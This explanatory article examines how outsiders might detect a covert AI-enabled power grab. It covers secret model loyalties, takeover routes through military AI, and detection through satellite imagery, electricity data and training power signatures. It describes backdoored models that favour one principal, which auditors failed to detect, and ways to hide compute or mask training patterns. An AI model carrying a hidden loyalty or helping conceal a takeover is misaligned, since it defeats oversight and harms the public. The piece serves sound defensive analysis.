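# What outsiders could detect of a covert AI power grab, and how early

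## What is a covert AI power grab, and which outside traces could it leave?

A covert AI power grab is a small group's hidden attempt to use advanced artificial intelligence to gain illegitimate control of a company, a state or more. The group could be inside a company that develops AI or a government that uses it. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep working afterwards. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued that AI could do these people's work, so their ability to refuse would no longer restrain someone who wants to rule alone. They were considering AI well beyond what existed when they published in April 2025, with systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

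If nobody inside such a group talked, whether outsiders could notice anything would depend on what the attempt needed from the outside world. Depending on the version, that could be enormous buildings or hardly anything.

### Three risk factors

Leaders of an institution could replace their staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Davidson and his co-authors call this singular loyalty, and it can be open. For example, a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can argue that military AI should follow the commander's orders, as soldiers do.

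In *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. The model may act on the loyalty only when a narrow trigger appears, such as a password, or it may look for a chance to help that actor in every conversation.

The last factor, exclusive access, means that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else, including those who would want to stop them. The three factors reinforce one another. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, one of which might eventually run military equipment without any employee knowing about the loyalty.

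Plotters in a company and plotters in a government have different things to hide. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that a company that develops AI has exclusive access by default but must conceal any loyalty it plants in the systems it sells. A head of state, he said, would have to intervene heavily to get exclusive access, but can push for loyal systems openly and claim good reasons at every step. Outsiders may then see everything the head of state does without recognizing its purpose.

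A future plotter may also not intend to seize power at first. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible stories begin with somebody who wants a moderate amount of power and later finds much more within reach. During that early period, the person's data centers, contracts and hiring look exactly like those of an ambitious executive because the person is not yet plotting anything.

### Units of computing

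Much of what outsiders can hope to measure is computing capacity, which developers use for training and inference. Training is making a model from data. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to do a researcher's work. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within its own organization, and it may begin months before the public gets the model, if the public ever does.

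An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia; a newer chip that does twice the work counts as two. Davidson and colleagues put an H100's capacity at about 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, of which 40% are useful in practice. They use a projection by the research organization Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have around 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, which comes to nearly 10²³ useful operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI systems did as much with each operation as a brain does, the company's chips could run the equivalent of between 1 million and 10 billion human workers.

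By the same arithmetic, one percent of that fleet would still support between 10,000 and 100 million such workers. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. Comparing the two numbers somewhat overstates what the plotters could do, since researchers also need chips to run their experiments. The estimate of how much computing equals a human brain is also a guess that spans four orders of magnitude. Even so, a secret project could do a great deal with a share of computing too small to stand out from the company's ordinary fluctuations.

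IT power is the electricity that a data center's computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. Outsiders can use it to estimate how many chips a building could run. If each H100, with its share of the server around it, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 140 megawatts of IT power could run 100,000 of them. An outsider who starts from the site's total power supply must first subtract the overhead, and working from satellite images introduces further errors.

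### What each stage takes from outside

An attempt has roughly three stages: preparing, gaining a capability lead, and converting that lead into lasting control over institutions, weapons or wealth. The stages can overlap, and some plotters could skip one. Davidson told Filan that a head of state who got a robot army to obey him would not need a superhuman strategist, because the strategy would be obvious.

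To prepare, the group gathers computing capacity, money and control over access within the organization. If it starts from nothing, it needs chips, land, grid connections and a lot of capital. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a forum post offered as opinion, without claims to rigor, considers a company that lets AI speed up its own AI research until the results surpass humans in every field of interest. The post puts the cost at $70 million to $2 trillion, with a working assumption of $10 billion to $100 billion. Such sums leave plenty of traces, but AI companies raise them anyway. The post notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $40 billion in March 2025.

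A plotter who already runs a large AI company doesn't need to buy most of what the plot requires. The plotter can either use a hidden site, meaning a data center whose existence or purpose is concealed, or use diversion, which needs no new building because it moves computing capacity in a known data center from its stated use to a secret one.

Planting a secret loyalty may need almost no extra computing. Developers routinely adjust finished models by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on selected examples. In an experiment described in the research agenda on secret loyalties, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used fine-tuning to give existing Qwen-2.5 models narrow loyalties, so that the models favored a chosen principal under specific conditions. The electricity use of such an experiment would not look unusual. A broad loyalty in a leading commercial model is harder, and the research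 agenda treats it as an open question whether present methods can produce one. Davidson and his co-authors thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to slip a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. But the people most likely to notice would be colleagues of whoever planted it, and the public would learn what they know only if one of them talked.

Gaining a capability lead means having AI far stronger than anyone else has, or than anyone else believes exists. The main input is inference, meaning many copies of a model doing research in parallel, plus the experiments they run. Better algorithms are software, so there are no physical deliveries for outsiders to notice. If the company has spare chips, outsiders may see no change. If it doesn't, it has to divert chips from other uses, and customers may see tighter usage limits, slower answers or a postponed release. Hiring could fall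 while research speeds up, because AI systems do the work that new staff would have done.

The forum post raises the possibility that somebody could add up a company's inference capacity, compare it with what its public models use, and find far too much left over. It also gives reasons to doubt that this would work. The calculation requires knowing how much computing each model uses and how many people use it. Most data center construction would come before the decisive acceleration, and data centers serving weak models to consumers look very similar to those running powerful internal agents. Outsiders could not rely on official disclosure either, because when Davidson and colleagues wrote, they found no requirement for companies to publish the capabilities of models used only internally.

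One reader of the post replied that if only one or two firms could make such a leap, foreign governments and others could identify those firms and concentrate on them. Narrowing the search this way is probably the outsiders' best structural advantage. But those firms also have the largest and noisiest legitimate operations in the industry.

Visible traces vary most at the conversion stage. Davidson and colleagues describe four routes through military AI. A leader may command systems built to obey him, a developer may call on systems with a secret loyalty, a group with superior cyber capabilities may hack the state's systems, or a group may secretly build up new forces. The first three routes use robots and drones that the armed forces have already bought openly for their own reasons. Only the fourth needs its own factories and materials. Davidson and colleagues call raising a private army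 today "inherently slow and visible" because it takes many people a long time. Automated design and manufacturing could reduce both the people and the time needed.

Even new factories might not reveal a coming power grab. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a company automates its own workforce and builds a vast commercial base of general-purpose robots and plants. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the robots manufacture small drones and uses them to seize the capital. Outsiders could have photographed every plant beforehand without seeing anything military. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want oversight to be based on what machinery could produce, whatever its owner intends.

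A head of state with superior AI could also turn that advantage into power through offices and laws, by using it to win elections, prosecuting opponents selectively and replacing officials with loyal AI systems. Appointments, court cases and emergency decrees are public in most democracies, so outsiders would see many traces but would argue over what they mean.

### Who is watching

Outsiders, meaning anyone without inside access, differ in what they can see. Journalists and independent researchers rely on open-source intelligence, which is material that anyone can read or buy, such as satellite images, building permits, company filings and job postings. Investors see accounts and hear what a company promises in return for their money. Customers know how the service behaves and can test the models they pay for. Rival firms compete for the same chips, engineers and sites, so they may be the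 first to notice an unexplained shortage. Regulators can sometimes demand documents, within legal limits.

Foreign governments have satellites and intelligence services, and a strong motive to use them. Under one deterrence proposal, the United States and China would each watch the other's progress and threaten to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists computing capacity, chips and data centers as the key things to observe, and argues that observing them is a bigger problem than the proposal's supporters acknowledge.

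The people who notice signs of a power grab are often not the people who can act on them. A customer may notice a strange change in service but can only cancel the subscription, while a legislator who could hold hearings may see none of it. Exposure, as used here, happens only when outsiders who can act have evidence they find convincing.

That evidence can arrive as a leak or as a signature. A leak happens when someone with inside information passes it to an outsider, for example by sending a memo to a reporter or selling a secret to a foreign spy. A signature is a trace that outsiders can measure, such as a new substation beside a data center. A job advertisement counts as a signature even though the company wrote it, because anyone can read it without an insider's help. The behavior of a model that customers can test is also a signature. Davidson pointed out to Filan that a secret loyalty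 could come to light years later if someone had stored the model and a new testing method came along.

The table sorts the main signatures by the stage at which they would appear, with an innocent cause for each.

| Signature | Stage | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| New or enlarged data centers | Preparing | Growing commercial demand |
| Grid connections, generators, cooling equipment | Preparing; capability lead | Ordinary expansion, backup supply |
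| Purchases of chips and related equipment | Preparing | Stockpiling, replacement of old hardware |
| Fundraising or spending that known products do not explain | Preparing; capability lead | Investment ahead of revenue |
| Changes in hiring, departures or publications | Preparing; capability lead | Cost cutting, commercial secrecy |
| Tighter limits or slower service for customers | Capability lead | A surge in demand, technical faults |
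| Late, restricted or cancelled model releases | Capability lead | Safety or security concerns, high running costs |
| A released model that favors one person or organization | Capability lead; conversion | Accidental bias from training |
| Robot factories, drone parts, weapons materials | Conversion | Civilian industry, lawful defense work |
| Contracts, appointments or command rules that concentrate control | Conversion | Administrative reform, a real emergency |

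### The lack of a known case

No covert AI power grab is known, so nobody can check the table against a real case. Past coups are only a partial guide. Davidson and colleagues count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but people carried them out, not AI systems. There is even less precedent for a coup by a technology company. The closest example Davidson could give Filan was the "banana republic", where a rich American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a state.

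The evidence therefore has to come from related cases, which can mislead in both directions. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, the episode was a false alarm, since the sign appeared without a power grab. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, by contrast, auditors missed real loyalties. With realistic means, auditors who could only question the models and read their answers failed to tell the loyal models from ordinary ones. Asking the models outright never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

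For each signature, outsiders would ideally have a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sign is if a power grab is under way than if none is. If tighter customer limits were certain during an attempt but also appeared in half of all ordinary years, seeing them in a given year would only double the odds that an attempt was under way. Outsiders can estimate how often a sign appears in ordinary years by watching how AI companies normally operate. They have no cases of AI power grabs to count, so they must estimate how likely the sign is during one from what an attempt would need and from other kinds of secret programs.

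## What can satellite images show about a data center?

Outsiders can measure new construction better than any other signature in the table. Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains how its researchers use satellite photographs to estimate the number of chips. The early steps are mostly counting, but the later ones depend increasingly on assumptions about equipment that no camera can see.

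### From a photograph to a number of chips

The researchers usually learn the town or county from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, then search images of that area. For example, they learned about Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. They searched Madison County, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

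From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, so researchers check for three kinds of equipment around it. Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and usually stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, most of them diesel, form neat rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China it often has its own building. The combination of all three distinguishes a modern AI data center from a factory.

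Next, the researchers identify the type of cooling and then count and measure the fans, which requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few very large fans, while an air-cooled chiller has many small ones. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, each unit has 24 fans, so the researchers classed the units as chillers. To estimate how much heat a unit can remove, they use a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Its inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies.

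Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so cooling capacity indicates electrical capacity:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the whole facility's power, the researchers multiply IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better information about the site.

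The last step converts power into computing:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networks)

For non-Nvidia chips, the combined overhead factor is 1.74. If such a chip drew 500 watts, 79 megawatts would supply about 91,000 of them. The researchers can rarely see which chips a building contains, so they infer the type from what the owner had probably bought three months earlier. To get H100-equivalents, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed and divide by the speed of an H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

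### The arithmetic for Google's site in Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute count as one ton of cooling, and one cooling-tower ton is 4,396 watts. The permit figure therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 212 megawatts, which is within one percent of the model's estimate.

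The next step, from cooling capacity to IT power, is much harder to follow. Cooling capacity should lie between the IT power and the power of the whole facility. At Google's usual ratio of facility power to IT power, 210.5 megawatts of cooling would mean at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts for each building. Neither page explains the difference, though the Omaha page links to a separate calculation. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for chips that use more power. If 79 megawatts is right, someone who counted the fans correctly and applied the general formula would have overestimated the building's power by more than a factor of two.

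At 79 megawatts each, three buildings total 237 megawatts. The page lists their combined speed as 3.93 × 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 199,000 H100s. Subtracting each entry in the site's timeline from the next gives each building's contribution.

| Building | Estimated start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 1,980 W |
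| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1,650 W |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 710 W |
| Whole site | | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1,190 W |

The third building accounts for more than half of the estimated computing, although it draws no more power than the others. The difference comes from the assumption that Google filled it with newer chips. No outsider has seen those chips, and the building's starting date is also an estimate, based on a May 2026 image showing little construction work left.

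Two other Google sites show how much the assumption matters. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* also lists 237 megawatts, but only 101,000 H100-equivalents, because the researchers think the chips there are older. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, in a version from August 2026, lists the same power but 339,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the Papillion estimate.

The estimates also change without any change at the site. An earlier entry in Epoch AI's satellite viewer listed Omaha at 108,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, but Omaha's page now lists 88,000 for the same month and the same power. The listed cost of $9.0 billion is the power estimate multiplied by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so it is not separate evidence of the site's size.

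The Omaha page names Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user and marks this "speculative."

### How far off the estimates can be

The amount of heat a cooling unit removes depends on how its operator runs it. According to the product specifications, true capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts. An earlier version of the documentation, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, attributed this range to fan speed, which a still photograph can't show.

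In practice, Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where its researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. In other cases, they compared its results with figures such as estimates based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those figures. However, the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so these comparisons are slightly weaker evidence of its accuracy. The largest error was bigger before the adjustment.

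Epoch AI now expects a data center's true IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of any single estimate 80% of the time, which means between 71% and 140% of the estimate. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish news article from January 2026, gave an older and slightly wider range of 66% to 150%, which people still quote. For Omaha, the current range is about 169 to 332 megawatts. This range covers only power, and the uncertainty about chip types is additional.

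The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on it, even though such a building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

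Using several independent sources narrows the range considerably. For each building at Abilene, the researchers had six estimates of total facility power, drawn from direct reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers. The estimates ran from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147. But most of the sources that make an estimate reliable are documents the owner or a public authority chose to publish, and a plotter would presumably publish less.

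### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's installed AI computing capacity on November 6, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. The database lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. It has grown quickly since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which described 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered.

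The often quoted 15% is the share Epoch's researchers had located by November 2025. 404 Media reported it correctly. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* wrongly called it a "hidden subset." The 15% was the share on the map, and about 85% was missing at the time.

Most of the computing missing from the database is probably not secret. The database favors the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many data centers below 100 megawatts get little publicity, and those below about 10 megawatts are even harder to detect from orbit because, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains, they can do without cooling towers. Still, an outsider using the database to add up all the computing that a group might command would miss about half of it, give or take a quarter.

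### Checking what companies claim

Satellite images are more convincing when used to test a specific claim. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, does this for two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch's image annotations, so the study is not a fully independent check of Epoch's method.

The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in October 2024. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards there. Khazna said on October 15 that it had broken ground, and a free image from the day before, with pixels ten meters wide, confirmed this. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that even the foundations were unfinished. If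 the metal supports visible in later images are the structures Khazna meant, they were only nearing completion in August.

Khazna had also promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. In April it said that an "initial project phase" would end in December 2026, which matched the images much better. These discrepancies don't suggest a plot, since companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress, and FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have used "steel structures" in another sense.

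The second site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. By 2025 the local utility had stated the capacity of two of its substations, one small and one of roughly 150 megawatts. Satellite images showed a third, about as large as the bigger one, which suggested that it too could supply some 150 megawatts. The utility's plans confirmed this. xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and expected another 150 through the new substation. The study's estimate from the cooling equipment alone was much less precise, between 200 and 500 megawatts.

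Colossus also generated its own electricity with gas turbines, which led to the clearest case so far of outside observers catching an AI company doing something it had not made public. According to FAS, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. By April 2025, observers had hired an airplane and photographed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

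The photographs showed how many turbines stood at the site. FAS does not report how many were running, which is hard to tell from an ordinary photograph. The case also depended on local people who already knew where to look and had a permit figure to compare with their count. Without that figure, the photographs would have shown only a large data center with many turbines.

### Signs that the machines are running

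Ordinary images give some clues about whether a data center is running. At Papillion, Epoch AI assumed that two buildings were running because vapor rose from their cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on a site in Inner Mongolia, uses a subtler sign, the movement of fans. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan blade leaves colored smears in the image. The researchers concluded that one building was running in June 2025 because its structure was finished and smears appeared above it. In March 2026, another building had cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so they judged that it was not yet working at full capacity.

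Heat should be more direct evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that infrared images could identify working data centers, whose temperature may stay within a narrow range all day because the chips and cooling run constantly. Low resolution has limited this method. Landsat-8, a public satellite, takes thermal images with pixels 100 meters wide, so a large data hall fills only a few of them. Clouds also leave gaps in the coverage, as *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out.

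SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, released one of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. It said that the heat of the chillers and transformers made clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. SatVu was describing its own product, and it did not compare the heat with meter readings, so the announcement does not show how precisely anyone could estimate the power in use. The site was also a bitcoin mine. Bitcoin mining chips turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do, so thermal imaging cannot distinguish mining from AI computing.

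SatVu launched the HotSat-2 satellite in March 2026. FAS expects the satellite's images to show useful detail at data centers, but leaves testing this to future research. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* gives a more skeptical assessment, noting that HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared, not in the longer-wave thermal band. However, that paper is about data centers on the seabed, which are much harder targets than rooftop chillers because their heat spreads through the water before any of it reaches the surface.

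Satellites can also measure exhaust gases from data centers that burn their own fuel. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour, to track emissions from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, xAI's second and larger Memphis data center. As the plant increased its output, emissions rose far above what its permit implied. TEMPO's pixels measure 2 by 4.5 kilometers, so the method suits a plant large enough to power a site of nearly one gigawatt. It would not work on a data center that takes its electricity from the grid, because the pollution then comes from power stations elsewhere.

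### How much warning construction gives

A large data center takes a long time to build, and most of the work happens in the open. At Omaha, land clearing began in November 2021 and the first building started running in April 2024, 29 months later. At Horinger the same process took 20 months. Epoch AI found that the sites in its first release took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. The shortest time is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

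Satellite images let outsiders follow a data center's construction, from cleared land to foundations, steel, a roof and finally cooling equipment. Before the roof goes on, the floor layout may also show how many rows of computers the owner plans. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a data center begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place. By that estimate, an observer who first notices a site when its roof is complete would have about five months before it begins operating.

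Other analysts use the same stages to forecast delays. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes satellite-based estimates by the analytics company SynMax that several large American projects would finish more than three months late. The companies denied this. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute, but anyone can settle it by photographing the sites on the promised completion dates.

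For someone looking for a covert AI power grab, satellite images give early warning only of computing capacity. A company with no secret plans would build the same data centers at the same speed, so new construction is very little evidence for or against a plot. The images can still show roughly how much computing a known site could provide, and rule out claims that a half-finished building is already operating. If a plotter started from nothing, they might also reveal a large site that no known business explains.

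Diverting existing computing capacity to a secret project would involve no construction for satellites to photograph. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Even when a building's purpose is known, its users may not be, because AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon under agreements that Epoch AI says are often secret. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If Omaha is typical, between 47 and 95 of its 237 megawatts go unused on average, and a secret project could run on part of that margin without additional cooling fans.

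## Can outsiders tell what a known data center is being used for?

Satellite images can show roughly how much computing a data center could provide, but people who already run an AI company don't need a new one. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* points out that the data centers such a company already uses to serve customers look much like ones that run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

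*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt data center where Meta installed about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in five buildings. According to the paper, Meta can use the cluster for either training or inference. The same racks could therefore serve customers and work on a secret project on the same day, without any rewiring.

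If nobody leaks, outsiders can try to infer a site's use from patterns in its electricity consumption. They can also add up the chip capacity used by the company's known activities and check whether much is left over.

### Who can see the electricity readings

The company that runs a data center has the most detailed power readings. At Meta's site, the power supply in each rack averages its consumption over one second, and Meta logs a value every few seconds. Even these readings need correcting, because they are consistently too high. Meta's engineers found the error by comparing the readings with those from an oscilloscope and from better sensors on the panels that feed several racks.

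The utility measures electricity use for the site as a whole. Utilities use these site-level load profiles to plan capacity and grid connections, according to *From Servers to Sites* (2026). If several companies rent space in a building, the total doesn't show which of them is using more electricity, and the landlord may not know either. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) says that companies leasing out data center space often know little about how much power individual racks or servers use.

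Grid operators notice sudden changes in data centers' power use. In 2024, after a fault on a high-voltage line in Virginia, 1.5 gigawatts of data center load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation published a report on it. Routine readings of power use rarely become public, because the largest cloud companies consider them commercially sensitive.

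US federal statistics don't fill the gap. Grist reported in November 2026 that surveys of utilities generally sort customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, so data centers have no category of their own. In March, the US Energy Information Administration, which collects the country's energy statistics, announced three voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the region of Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center.

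The pilots ask about annual electricity consumption and on-site generation, and the EIA said that a second round would cover at least three more states. Senator Warren's office (2026) reported that the agency planned to finish the first pilots by September 30, 2026, and then conduct a mandatory national survey. A Senate bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would require the agency to measure data centers' electricity use. Companies may resist. The journalist Kearney reported that the agency used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024, but the survey stopped after two mining companies sued.

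Even complete answers to these questions would give only a coarse picture to someone looking for a secret project. A company with 20 data centers can answer a pilot survey in full while reporting on only one of them. Annual totals also make brief increases harder to see. If a secret project raised a site's consumption by a quarter for four months, its annual total would rise by only about 8%.

### An estimate for 403 data centers

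Researchers therefore have to estimate how much electricity data centers use. The most detailed recent attempt is *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), which a Harvard-led team published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. The team identified 675 American data centers of the largest class and kept the 403 whose floor area it could establish. It had capacity figures for 397 of these and estimated the other six with a statistical model.

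Capacity is what a site could draw, and the team had no readings of what the sites actually drew. So for each site they multiplied three numbers:

electricity per year = capacity × hours in a year × load factor

The load factor is the average share of its capacity that a site uses. Guidi and his co-authors tried four load factors. The 403 sites have an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, including cooling, so they would have consumed about 141 terawatt-hours if all of them had run at full power from May 2024 to April 2025, the year the study covers.

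| Assumed load factor | Estimated electricity use |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | 68 TWh |
| 0.58 (central scenario) | 82 TWh |
| 0.663 | 93 TWh |
| 0.70 | 99 TWh |

The highest result is almost 50% larger than the lowest, and the whole difference comes from the assumption. The national total may still be reasonable, because sites that run harder than assumed offset others that run less, but errors can't cancel this way in an estimate for a single site. If the owner moved a fifth of the chips to a secret project, the estimate would not change, because nothing in the formula depends on what the chips are doing. In Harvard's announcement of the study, Brownstein says the data were not enough to separate AI from general-purpose computing at each site.

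The study also misses some data centers. Its 142 sites in Virginia used the equivalent of about 15% of the state's electricity sales, while Dominion Energy, the largest seller there, estimated that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The percentages cover different periods and customers, so missing sites can explain only part of the gap.

Utility records will become less complete if more data centers generate their own power, because that electricity may never pass through the public grid and so won't appear in utility sales. In June 2026, according to Grist, gas generators with about 2 gigawatts of capacity supplied four American data centers directly, and developers had proposed another 143 gigawatts, equal to about 12% of US generating capacity in 2024. Many of the 74 proposed plants may never be built, since only about two dozen had construction permits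 under the Clean Air Act. But a gas plant needs an air permit and produces exhaust, which researchers have measured from space at Colossus 2. Outsiders may therefore be able to get a rough hourly measure of a site's power even without the utility's records.

### How training shows up in the power supply

A data center's total electricity use is a poor guide to the kind of work it is doing, but second-to-second changes in consumption are a better one. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in step. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change, which takes a lot of power. Then the chips exchange their results, and consumption falls until the next round begins.

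*EasyRider* (2026) reports that large training clusters can shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, and that they do so every few seconds. These swings can damage equipment and destabilize the grid, and *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) presents joint work by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia on reducing them. A cloud data center's total load changes over minutes or hours, because it runs millions of small, unrelated jobs.

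The power swings can be measured outside the building. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that because the chips stay in step, the same jump reaches the substation and the grid connection. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centers to grid oscillations of about one cycle per second. Someone who measured such an oscillation from a distance would have reason to think a large training run was under way in the region, but would still have to find out where it was and who was running it.

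Vercellino and colleagues compared the power use of training and inference on a smaller scale, taking readings every tenth of a second on computers with four H100 chips each. When 16 of these computers trained an image generator, their combined power use varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The largest changes came while the software paused to test the quality of its images. For inference, they ran Llama-3 70B, a language model that anyone can download, on a single computer. The computer's power use leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts once it received about 25 prompts per second, apart from some sudden drops.

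The contrast between training and answering prompts is greater in a large data center, because the power draw of thousands of computers answering unrelated prompts doesn't rise and fall together. When computers fluctuate independently, their total fluctuation grows only with the square root of their number. The total for 10,000 independent computers therefore fluctuates 100 times as much as the power draw of one, compared with 10,000 times as much when they train a model in step.

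Different kinds of computing work are easy to distinguish with a sensor next to the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five seconds of data, a classifier could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. But an inspector would have to enter the data center to attach the sensor, so outsiders, as defined here, could not use this method.

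*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on a site's power supply could detect. Its method looks for the training cycle, which the paper says repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The cycle speeds up and slows down during a run because every round has to wait for the slowest chip, so the method tracks the changing frequency with a technique borrowed from sonar. Given five minutes of readings, taken at least twice a second, it detected at least 96% of training runs at sites that were supposed to do only inference, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

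At that rate, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Combining a whole day's readings works much better. Even when the simulated operator tried to disguise its training, the method caught at least 87% of runs in a day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. An observer who watched all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database this way would get a false alarm about every ten days.

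All these results come from simulated electricity data, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center to check them against. Their method also reacts to any load with a similar rhythm, even if it isn't training. Hardly anyone could supply the readings the method needs. It uses two per second, or 63 million a year, whereas the EIA asks for one annual figure in its pilot surveys.

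Some operators already remove the power pattern of training for legitimate reasons. To protect the grid, Meta developed software that gives its chips filler calculations during pauses in training. The software reduces performance by less than 3%, and Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the power pulses from a large training cluster. The absence of a training pattern is therefore very weak evidence that no training is taking place.

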